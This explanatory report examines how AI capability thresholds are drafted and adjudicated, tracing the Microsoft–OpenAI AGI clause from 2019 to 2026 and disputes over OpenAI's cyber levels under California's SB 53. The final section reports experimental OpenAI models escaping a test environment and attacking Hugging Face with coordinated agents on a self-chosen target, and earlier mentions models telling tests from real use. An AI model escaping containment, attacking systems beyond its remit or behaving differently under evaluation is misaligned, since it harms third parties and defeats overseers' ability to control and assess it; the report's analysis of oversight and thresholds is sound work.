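# Writing AI capability thresholds that courts and auditors can adjudicate

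## What a capability threshold is and who has to rule on it

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that changes someone's rights or duties when a system reaches it. Depending on the document, crossing the threshold may end a licence, oblige a developer to add safeguards, or bring a model under a regulator's supervision. Lawyers would call the crossing a trigger, meaning the event that brings a clause's consequence into force. Companies and legislators write these thresholds because they need rules now for systems that nobody has built yet. Disputes usually arise later, when one side believes a system has crossed the threshold, the other disagrees, and an outsider has to decide.

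Some licence contracts contain capability thresholds. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), or through 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 limit is a long-stop date, a fixed date on which the consequence follows whether or not the trigger has occurred. OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Six months after the announcement, the two companies removed the threshold from the revenue-sharing terms, and the payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026).

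AI developers also set thresholds for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capabilities to the safeguards those capabilities require. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for the automation of AI research in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It will treat the threshold as met if it determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to such automation.

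The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) classes this figure as a proxy for capability, because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead concern risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. To connect a model's abilities to these levels of harm, someone has to estimate how many attacks people will attempt, how often they will succeed and how much harm each success will do, with and without the model.

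### Faithful definitions and proxies

Drafters can describe the capability itself or choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For example, a contract could double a customer's fee once the supplier's AI system "can do the work of a junior engineer". This is a faithful definition, meaning that it states what the drafters care about, even if people can disagree about whether a system meets it. The contract could instead use a proxy and double the fee once the system "scores 80 percent on test T".

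A system can pass a proxy test without having the capability, or have the capability and fail the test. The supplier might train its system on thousands of problems like those in T, so that it scores 84 percent but still cannot keep a customer's software running for a week. Another system might do everything the customer used to hire junior engineers for but score 74 percent, because it needs twenty minutes per problem and T allows ten. Under the proxy wording, the customer pays double for the system that cannot do the job and the ordinary fee for the one that can. The faithful wording avoids both results, but it leaves the parties to argue about which junior engineer they had in mind, with how much supervision, and whether a system that can do nine-tenths of the job does the job.

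A proxy can also change the behaviour of the people it binds. UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) summarises a 1991 example from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A teacher can work on pupils' test scores or on their creativity, but the school sees only the scores, so pay that depends heavily on scores may draw effort away from creativity. An AI threshold can encourage either higher or lower scores. A supplier whose fee doubles at 80 percent wants a high score, while a developer that would lose income or face costly safeguards at 80 percent has a reason to stay below that score.

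Numbers alone do not turn a definition into a proxy. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and it explains the doubling with arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. This arithmetic makes the definition much more precise, but the definition still describes the development that worries Anthropic, and no single test can show whether that development has occurred.

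The choice between a precise term and a vague one is partly about when to spend money. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) separates the "front-end" costs of foreseeing events and writing terms for them from the "back-end" costs of proving in court what happened. A precise term moves more of the work to the front end. Deferring that work with a vague term can be cheaper, because the parties would have to think through every possible future at signing, while a court need examine only the one that occurred. This is an argument for faithful wording in AI contracts, since few people who sign one today could design the test they will want in five years.

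### What people know and what they can prove

Economists' standard explanation for accepting a proxy is that what the parties care about can be observable without being verifiable, meaning provable to an outside decision-maker at acceptable cost. Scott and Triantis quote the economist Oliver Hart, who used his own book as an example. The book's quality was observable because anyone could read it and judge. But if Hart's royalties had depended on quality, neither he nor Oxford University Press could easily have proved in a dispute that the book met a specified standard. The royalties depended instead on verifiable consequences of quality, such as sales.

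The hypothetical engineering contract has the same structure. After a month with the system, engineers on both sides may privately agree that it does a junior engineer's work. But once the fee depends on the answer, the customer has a reason to deny it, and a judge who has never written software must decide which side's engineers to believe.

Commercial contracts are full of terms such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care", although the theory, taken strictly, implies that parties will never use them. Scott and Triantis trace the mismatch to a mistaken picture of courts. A civil court compares the cases that two parties present, rather than searching for the truth on its own or insisting on certainty. Where the standard is vague, each party in effect offers a proxy for it, and the court picks the closer one. The supplier might bring its score on T, and the customer a log of the repairs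 its staff had to make. Even if the court sometimes errs, the promise gives a party some reason to perform as long as that party is more likely to lose after breaking it than after keeping it.

Their argument also draws on a view common among litigation experts, that the truthful side can usually prove its case more cheaply than the untruthful one. That view fits less well here because the developer normally holds the model, the test records and the computing budget, so it may be able to produce evidence far more cheaply than anyone else, whichever side is right.

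A condition is an uncertain event on which a duty depends. (English lawyers also use the word in a separate sense, for a term so important that violating it lets the other side end the contract.) A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires when the duty falls due. In the invented contract, the threshold is a condition, so nobody breaches the contract when the system reaches 80 percent or fails to. The customer breaches it if the system reaches 80 percent and the customer then refuses to pay the higher fee.

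The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. Under the general American rule that Scott and Triantis describe, a plaintiff who sues for breach must prove an enforceable promise, the failure to perform it and the amount of the loss, while the defendant must prove defences such as mistake. Parties can reallocate these burdens directly in the contract or indirectly through the order of payment. A buyer who has paid a deposit must sue to recover it, whereas a seller who took no deposit must sue for the price.

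The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In ordinary civil cases, American courts apply the "preponderance of the evidence" and English courts the "balance of probabilities", and both mean more likely than not. Safety frameworks often apply a different standard. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the evidence puts the chance of such a capability at 30 percent, a developer that must act unless it can rule the capability out has to act, but a claimant who must show that the capability probably exists loses.

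### Court, auditor and regulator

A court rules after the event, on a dispute that someone brings to it. The judge interprets the wording, hears evidence from both sides (usually including rival experts), finds the facts and orders the consequence. Because a court has to decide the case before it, it can give a workable meaning to a loosely drafted phrase, though it will sometimes hold that a phrase is too uncertain to enforce. Parties who want a decision-maker with more technical knowledge can appoint an arbitrator or a panel, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

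An auditor compares a subject with criteria fixed beforehand and gives an opinion on whether it conforms. The subject might be a developer's statement that none of its models has crossed a given threshold. Unlike judges, auditors award no damages, and they have much less room to supply missing meaning. The profession insists on "suitable criteria" because an audit opinion is of little use to a reader if two competent auditors could apply the same words to the same model and reach opposite answers. Many thresholds would be hard to audit by this standard. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify a crossing.

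Outside review of AI developers already exists in a looser form. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, with access to a private version of the company's risk report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is valuable as informed criticism, but it is not a finding that the models met or failed a criterion.

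A regulator has statutory powers and doesn't have to wait for a dispute or an injury before using them. It can demand information and designate a company or a model as subject to extra duties. The designation is legally binding, but the company can challenge it in court. Judges typically ask whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and had an adequate basis for its decision, and they leave much of the technical judgement to the regulator. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission designates models with systemic risk, and the EU's courts can review its decisions.

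### The questions a threshold must answer

Any of the following eight questions can become the whole dispute if the drafters leave it open.

1. Which system? On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing. A day earlier, in its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, because one concerns a company's trajectory and the other a single model. A licence that ended "when Anthropic meets the threshold" would turn on which of them the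 drafters had in mind.

2. Tested how? The test setup is the software, tools, prompts and budget with which someone tests a model, and the same model can score very differently under two setups. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, matters as much. In its log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. Models themselves add a complication: Bengio and colleagues report that they more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in the test at all.

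3. Tested by whom? The developer has the best access and also an interest in the result. An outside tester needs a right of access, and the drafters have to write that right down.

4. On what date? A system may gain an ability in one month, undergo testing in another and become the subject of a finding months later; METR published its view of the July models in November. Where payments stop at the threshold, each of those dates produces a different sum. Even a testing schedule needs care. Anthropic once completed its evaluations three days after a three-month interval whose definition it later called ambiguous.

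5. Proved to what standard, and by which side? In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already found a way around the problem. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the safeguard no longer depended on the disputed finding.

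6. Decided by whom? Anthropic treats its research threshold as met "if we determine" that the facts are present. Read literally, those words make the company's determination the trigger, and an outsider who proves that a model has the capability has not yet proved that the threshold is met. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

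7. With what consequence? Under the original version of Anthropic's policy, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the current version Anthropic separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. How hard anyone will fight over a definition depends a good deal on what follows from it.

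8. Revised how? Version 3.0 of the policy, effective on 24 February 2026, contained a phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take it to mean a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and these differ, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress. On 2 April Anthropic issued new wording that settled on progress in capabilities. It could do so in five weeks because it was the sole author. Parties to a contract need each other's consent for the same repair, and by the time they notice the ambiguity one of them may be profiting from it.

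## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft put a capability threshold in their contract in 2019, rewrote it in 2023 and 2025, and dropped it in April 2026. The three versions differed on who decides whether a system is AGI, what test they apply and what Microsoft loses as a result. A good deal of money depended on these terms, since Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

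### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI insisted on the right to cut off that access if its board determined that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The aim, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, was to keep potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. If Microsoft disagreed with the board's determination, it could only sue.

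The wording stayed private until the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The phrase comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which Willison (2026) quotes alongside the later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The charter used it to describe OpenAI's mission, which did not require settling how to count "most" work or how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may have. Those points must eventually be settled in a contract whose licence ends when a system meets the definition.

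When OpenAI announced the deal, it also described AGI quite differently, as a system that could master a field of study "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. A system could do most paid work better than the people now doing it without reaching world-expert level in anything, and another could master twenty sciences but be unable to drive a lorry. If the clause had reached a court soon after signing, each side could have quoted OpenAI's own words from 2019 to support a different threshold.

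Microsoft probably accepted such loose wording because few people there expected the clause to matter. GeekWire quotes early internal correspondence in which Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI research, wrote that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". The Decoder reports that everyone laughed at the clause in those days.

### 2023: "sufficient AGI"

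When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". OpenAI capped its investors' profits, and under the new test Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion at the time. The Information reported in December 2024 that documents OpenAI gave to investors put the total for its earliest investors at about $100 billion.

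The profit figure makes commercial sense, though it looks odd as a measure of intelligence. Once a system could earn Microsoft everything the cap allowed, Microsoft had much less to lose from giving up its exclusive rights. Profit served both as a proxy for capability and as a measure of what Microsoft was owed.

The board still made the determination, but Microsoft first had to approve the methodology and could not unreasonably withhold consent. A court might therefore only have to decide whether Microsoft's objection to a financial forecast was reasonable, which is a narrower question than whether a machine outperformed humans at most work.

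Published accounts of this version disagree on points that would have decided a dispute. In the passage that Willison quotes, The Information wrote that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate the profits, which suggests that the financial test replaced or narrowed the old definition. The Decoder's later article presents the two tests side by side. It also explains that the AI need not actually earn the returns, whereas The Decoder had earlier reported that the systems "need to generate" them. That difference alone could have moved the trigger by many years, since OpenAI then expected no annual profit until 2029. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Yet Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe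 a continuing risk that the board could cut Microsoft off. The journalists worked from leaks and summaries, and the agreement itself may be clearer.

### October 2025: a panel checks the declaration

By 2025 the two chief executives no longer agreed on how close AGI was or how to recognise it. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that it was close. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed this as "AGI hype" and proposed 10 percent annual growth in the world economy as the real test. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft withheld it while pressing OpenAI to remove the clause. The companies discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence" as one compromise, which would have kept the trigger but moved it further into the future.

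The agreement of October 2025 kept the AGI clause but required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would also lose far less from a declaration than before. Under the terms that OpenAI announced, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Verification would have ended its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. But the agreement did not count model architecture, model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research, so Microsoft would have kept its rights to them.

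The announced procedure protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but did not address a late one. The panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it. Every consequence of verification was unfavorable to Microsoft, so it had no reason to want a declaration. OpenAI's reason to make one grew over time, because the announced terms set no final date for the revenue share if the panel never verified AGI. The announcement also left out who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see, how long it could take and how sure it had to be.

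The same agreement gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI by itself or with others, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day. Computing power was a cruder measure than the definition of AGI that experts would apply to decide when Microsoft's rights ended, but the limit could work without a panel because Microsoft would know how much computation it was using as it trained each model.

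On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure readers that nothing between the two companies had changed. The companies wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

### April 2026: dates and a cap

Two months later the companies removed the threshold. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, points out that OpenAI may now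 never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

Nobody needs an expert on AI to apply these terms. The companies can still dispute what counts as revenue, but accountants and courts routinely handle such disputes.

### The contract in court

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused its leaders of abandoning their commitment to run it as a nonprofit for the good of humanity. The trial might have produced a ruling on what AGI is, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

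Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers framed *Musk v. Altman* so that the jury did not need a definition of AGI. She told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" of the kind they might meet in a patent dispute, The Information reported. The question was whether OpenAI's leaders had committed a breach of charitable trust, meaning they had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. She also barred both sides from detailing the risks of AGI. The jury's verdict on liability was advisory, and the judge would make the final decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*.

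AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims. The trial therefore made the contract's definition of AGI public, but the court did not interpret it. The trial is also weak evidence of how a court would have handled a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft, because a judge can decide whether people broke a promise about a charity's purpose without deciding whether AGI exists. If Microsoft had sued over the loss of its licence, the existence of AGI might have been the main issue.

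### How each version would have handled September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an AGI era at the launch of the company's model GPT-6 Astra. By then the remark had no effect on Microsoft's licence or the payments. It is still a useful test of the older versions of the clause, because a statement like this would have alarmed Microsoft's lawyers a year earlier.

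Under the 2019 version, the remark alone would have changed nothing, because the contract required a determination by the board, not a speech by the president. If the board had met the following week and determined that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, Microsoft would have sued, and the parties would first have argued about what the court was reviewing. OpenAI would have said that the contract gave the decision to its board, so the court should ask only whether the board had decided honestly. Microsoft would have replied that the board's determination was valid only if GPT-6 Astra was in fact AGI.

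If the court had reached the facts, much would have depended on the meaning of "work". Fortune describes OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable cognitive tasks, performed as well as a human or better. The contract isn't limited to cognitive tasks, and it requires the system to outperform humans, not just match them. Suppose, with invented figures, that cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of all wages, and that the model outperforms people at three-quarters of that work and at no physical work. It then outperforms them at only 45 percent of all work, measured by wages (0.60 × 0.75). The system would be AGI under the public definition but not under the contract. Counting jobs or tasks instead of wages would give different percentages.

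OpenAI would have brought comparisons between the model and skilled workers across many occupations, and customers who had handed whole jobs over to it. Microsoft would have brought records of failures and of the people still checking the output. It could collect these more easily than most outsiders because it ran OpenAI's models in its own products, although it had complained that OpenAI shared its methods selectively. Arguing in court that the models could not do very much would have been awkward for Microsoft, since it sells AI assistants on the strength of what they can do.

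Under the 2023 version, the parties would have had to argue over profit forecasts. Suppose the board expected GPT-6 Astra to earn $20 billion a year in profit for five years, or exactly $100 billion. Microsoft might have answered that a competitor would match the model after two years and halve its profits, reducing the total to $70 billion (20 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10), or that OpenAI would replace the model after eighteen months, reducing it to $30 billion. The model's abilities are identical in all three forecasts. The parties would also have had to agree whether to subtract training costs and whether to count profits from the next model.

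Microsoft's best option would have been to object to the methodology before anyone calculated a total. If a forecast ignored competition, Microsoft could reasonably have refused consent. But if it had then rejected every method that produced a figure above the threshold, a court could have found its refusals unreasonable. Judges are used to hearing rival financial experts, so this dispute would have been easier to try than the one under the 2019 wording. The result would have been a finding about markets, however, and only indirect evidence of what the AI system could do.

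Under the October 2025 version, the lawyers would first have argued over whether the remark was a "declaration". The published terms do not say what form a declaration takes, and OpenAI could have answered that talk of an era is not a formal notice about a system. If OpenAI had made a formal declaration, the case would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to want a slow panel because the revenue share ran until verification. The Decoder reported that share as 20 percent, so if OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year (again an invented figure), each extra month of deliberation would have been worth over $800 million to Microsoft. The parties would probably have fought over panel appointments, access to unreleased models and deadlines well before any expert gave a view on AGI.

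The panel would also have needed a test. If it applied the 2019 wording, it would have had the same problem as a judge in interpreting "work". Experts could judge the evidence better than a court could, but their expertise would not help them determine whether the drafters meant "work" to include plumbing.

### Why the companies dropped it

On the day the companies dropped the clause, Willison wrote that a contract depending on AGI needed "something a little more concrete" than the definition in OpenAI's charter. The obvious first explanation is that the trigger was unworkable, as his criticism suggests, and the clause's history supports this. Microsoft and OpenAI tried using a board, a profit forecast and a panel to decide whether AGI had been reached, and each revision left less of the decision to OpenAI's own judgement of its technology. The terms they finally agreed on depend on dates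 and financial figures. When they announced those terms, the companies wrote of simplifying the partnership and of "greater predictability". Altman and Nadella's differing views also suggest that any declaration of AGI would have ended in a dispute.

The other explanation is bargaining power. Microsoft had wanted the clause gone since at least 2025, when it used its veto over the restructuring to get a weaker version. By April 2026 OpenAI wanted things that only Microsoft could give, above all the freedom to sell through other cloud providers. Field notes that OpenAI was courting business customers while reportedly preparing to go public. After the Musk verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and said it was on track for one of the largest listings in history. Investors would want to know how much of OpenAI's revenue went to Microsoft and for how long,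 and a capped payment ending in 2030 is much easier to describe in a prospectus than one that ends when a panel verifies AGI.

The timing of the change suggests commercial bargaining. Nothing in the public record suggests that the definition became harder to apply between the statement of 27 February and the amendment of 27 April, while OpenAI's need for other cloud partners had clearly grown. The difficulty of deciding whether AGI had been reached better explains why the companies replaced the clause with dates. If Microsoft had simply wanted to put the threshold out of reach, switching to superintelligence was already an option. Under the amendment, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early, and Microsoft accepted a cap on those payments and lost its exclusivity. Commercial needs probably led the companies to renegotiate, and the clause was easy to trade away because neither could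 predict its outcome.

According to press reports on OpenAI's 2026 finances, part of Amazon's investment in the company depends on OpenAI either reaching AGI or listing its shares. If the reports are right, OpenAI agreed to a new AGI trigger at about the time it was getting rid of the old one, which complicates any claim that such triggers cannot work. The new condition is much safer to sign because anyone can check whether a company has listed its shares, and if the listing comes first, Amazon and OpenAI will never have to agree on what AGI means.

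## Safety framework thresholds and the disputes over OpenAI's cyber levels

Microsoft could have sued over the AGI clause because it was a party to the contract, but a developer's safety framework has no other party. Until 2026, an American developer that ignored its own framework risked criticism, and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers, but nobody could sue it just for not following the framework. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, it was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

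### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The Act requires large developers, defined by training compute and revenue, to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature let each developer choose its thresholds, so California enforces the developer's own wording. A developer that promises more therefore exposes itself to more claims.

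The Act also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, or about catastrophic risks from its models and how it manages them. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this exemption does not extend to the duty to comply. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless the court counts each day or each training run as a separate violation.

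OpenAI has published two documents that might be the framework in question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first issued in 2023, sets out the High and Critical levels. In May 2026 the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it expressly designates as its framework under the California Act, so the statutory duty to comply has applied to that document since then. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. A departure from the Preparedness Framework would probably not breach the statutory duty by itself, but a misleading statement about the departure could still violate the Act.

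The two documents describe cyber capabilities in nearly the same words. Tier 2 of the newer one closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High level, and Tier 3 repeats its Critical level almost exactly. But the consequences differ. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists safeguards for each level, and at Critical it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. In the newer document, OpenAI lists examples beside each tier instead of safeguards, and promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The newer document covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

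The documents also differ in how much harm they are meant to prevent. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks at SB 53's much lower level of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Courts often read an unclear phrase in light of its purpose, so a judge could give "critical systems" a wider meaning in the newer Frontier Governance Framework than in the Preparedness Framework.

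### The wording of High and Critical

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this in two ways. It could carry out entire attacks by itself on "reasonably hardened" targets, or it could find "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities and exploit them without a person doing the work. A hardened target is one whose owner has added defences beyond the basic ones. OpenAI introduces the two ways with "including", so a model might also reach High in another way.

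A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can work "without human intervention" to find and develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out complete, novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Each of the following phrases could decide a case.

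| Phrase | Level | Easier to meet | Harder to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reasonably hardened" | High | Current updates and ordinary defences | A competent security team watching the system |
| "operationally relevant" | High | Any flaw an attacker could use somewhere | Flaws in systems that attackers actually pursue |
| "all severity levels" | Critical | A range from minor to severe across all the systems tested | Every level in each system |
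| "many" | Critical | Several products of different kinds | A large share of all such systems |
| "critical systems" | Critical | Widely used software, such as browsers | Power grids, hospitals and banks |
| "without human intervention" | Critical | People may set the goal and ask for another attempt | No human input after the first instruction |
| "novel" | Critical | New combinations of known techniques | Techniques that no attacker has used before |

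If "all severity levels" is taken literally, a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and no minor ones would not meet the condition. No sensible drafter would want that, and a court would probably read the phrase as including even the most severe flaws, which OpenAI could have written instead.

### February 2026: the safeguards that High requires

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had already chosen to treat the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. The two sides therefore argued about what OpenAI had to do once the model had crossed the threshold, rather than whether it had crossed it.

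OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber capability include protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these protections only for models with both High cyber capability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability.

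The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI can fairly argue that the risk explains the safeguard, so a model without the autonomy to cause the harm does not need the protection. A separate entry on long-range autonomy partly supports each side. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category, which favours the Midas Project. But OpenAI headed that column "Potential response" and wrote that it would decide later how autonomy should affect deployment.

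The Midas Project has the stronger textual argument. A reader checking what High required would look in the safeguards column and find an instruction with no exception. OpenAI's account of its purpose is plausible, but OpenAI alone wrote the text and could have added the exception before releasing the model. The cyber tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework do not contain the disputed wording, so the same allegation would be harder to make about a model released after May.

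### July and August: whether a model had reached Critical

In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated agents. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. The break-in gave critics a reason to doubt that assessment.

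The second condition for Critical fits the incident best. The agents planned and carried out a long attack on a real company that was trying to keep intruders out, and they did so without a person directing each step. But Hugging Face is one target, and its defences may not have been "hardened" in OpenAI's sense. The agents may also have combined known methods skilfully without doing anything "novel", and nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI drafted the condition for a model that pursues a goal given by a person, so the wording fits awkwardly when agents choose a target themselves, though it would be strange to count that as less dangerous.

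On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It said Astra had played no part in the break-in. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

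OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, however, which raises the question of whether its promise to "halt further development" had taken effect. On a strict reading, it had. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule the crossing out, and on that approach Astra was Critical from 7 August. OpenAI has two possible answers. The first is that the promise applies to a model that reaches Critical, and in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule that out. The second is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, that obliges OpenAI to write the standard down, which it could do on the day of the finding. OpenAI would still have duties after that, because it separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development,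 but the halt, which is the part outsiders could most easily check, would be over.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI later explained that the two-week suspension followed the Hugging Face break-in, when it needed to secure its training systems. The break-in, a publicly visible incident, had therefore stopped more training by then than the threshold had. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, though it told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

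### September: the evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, making it the company's first model at that level. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier, and it released the model two days after the designation. By then it had concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so the designation itself did not stop the training or the release.

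OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warned that some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. The company therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities while taking it. On another internal test, which used software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

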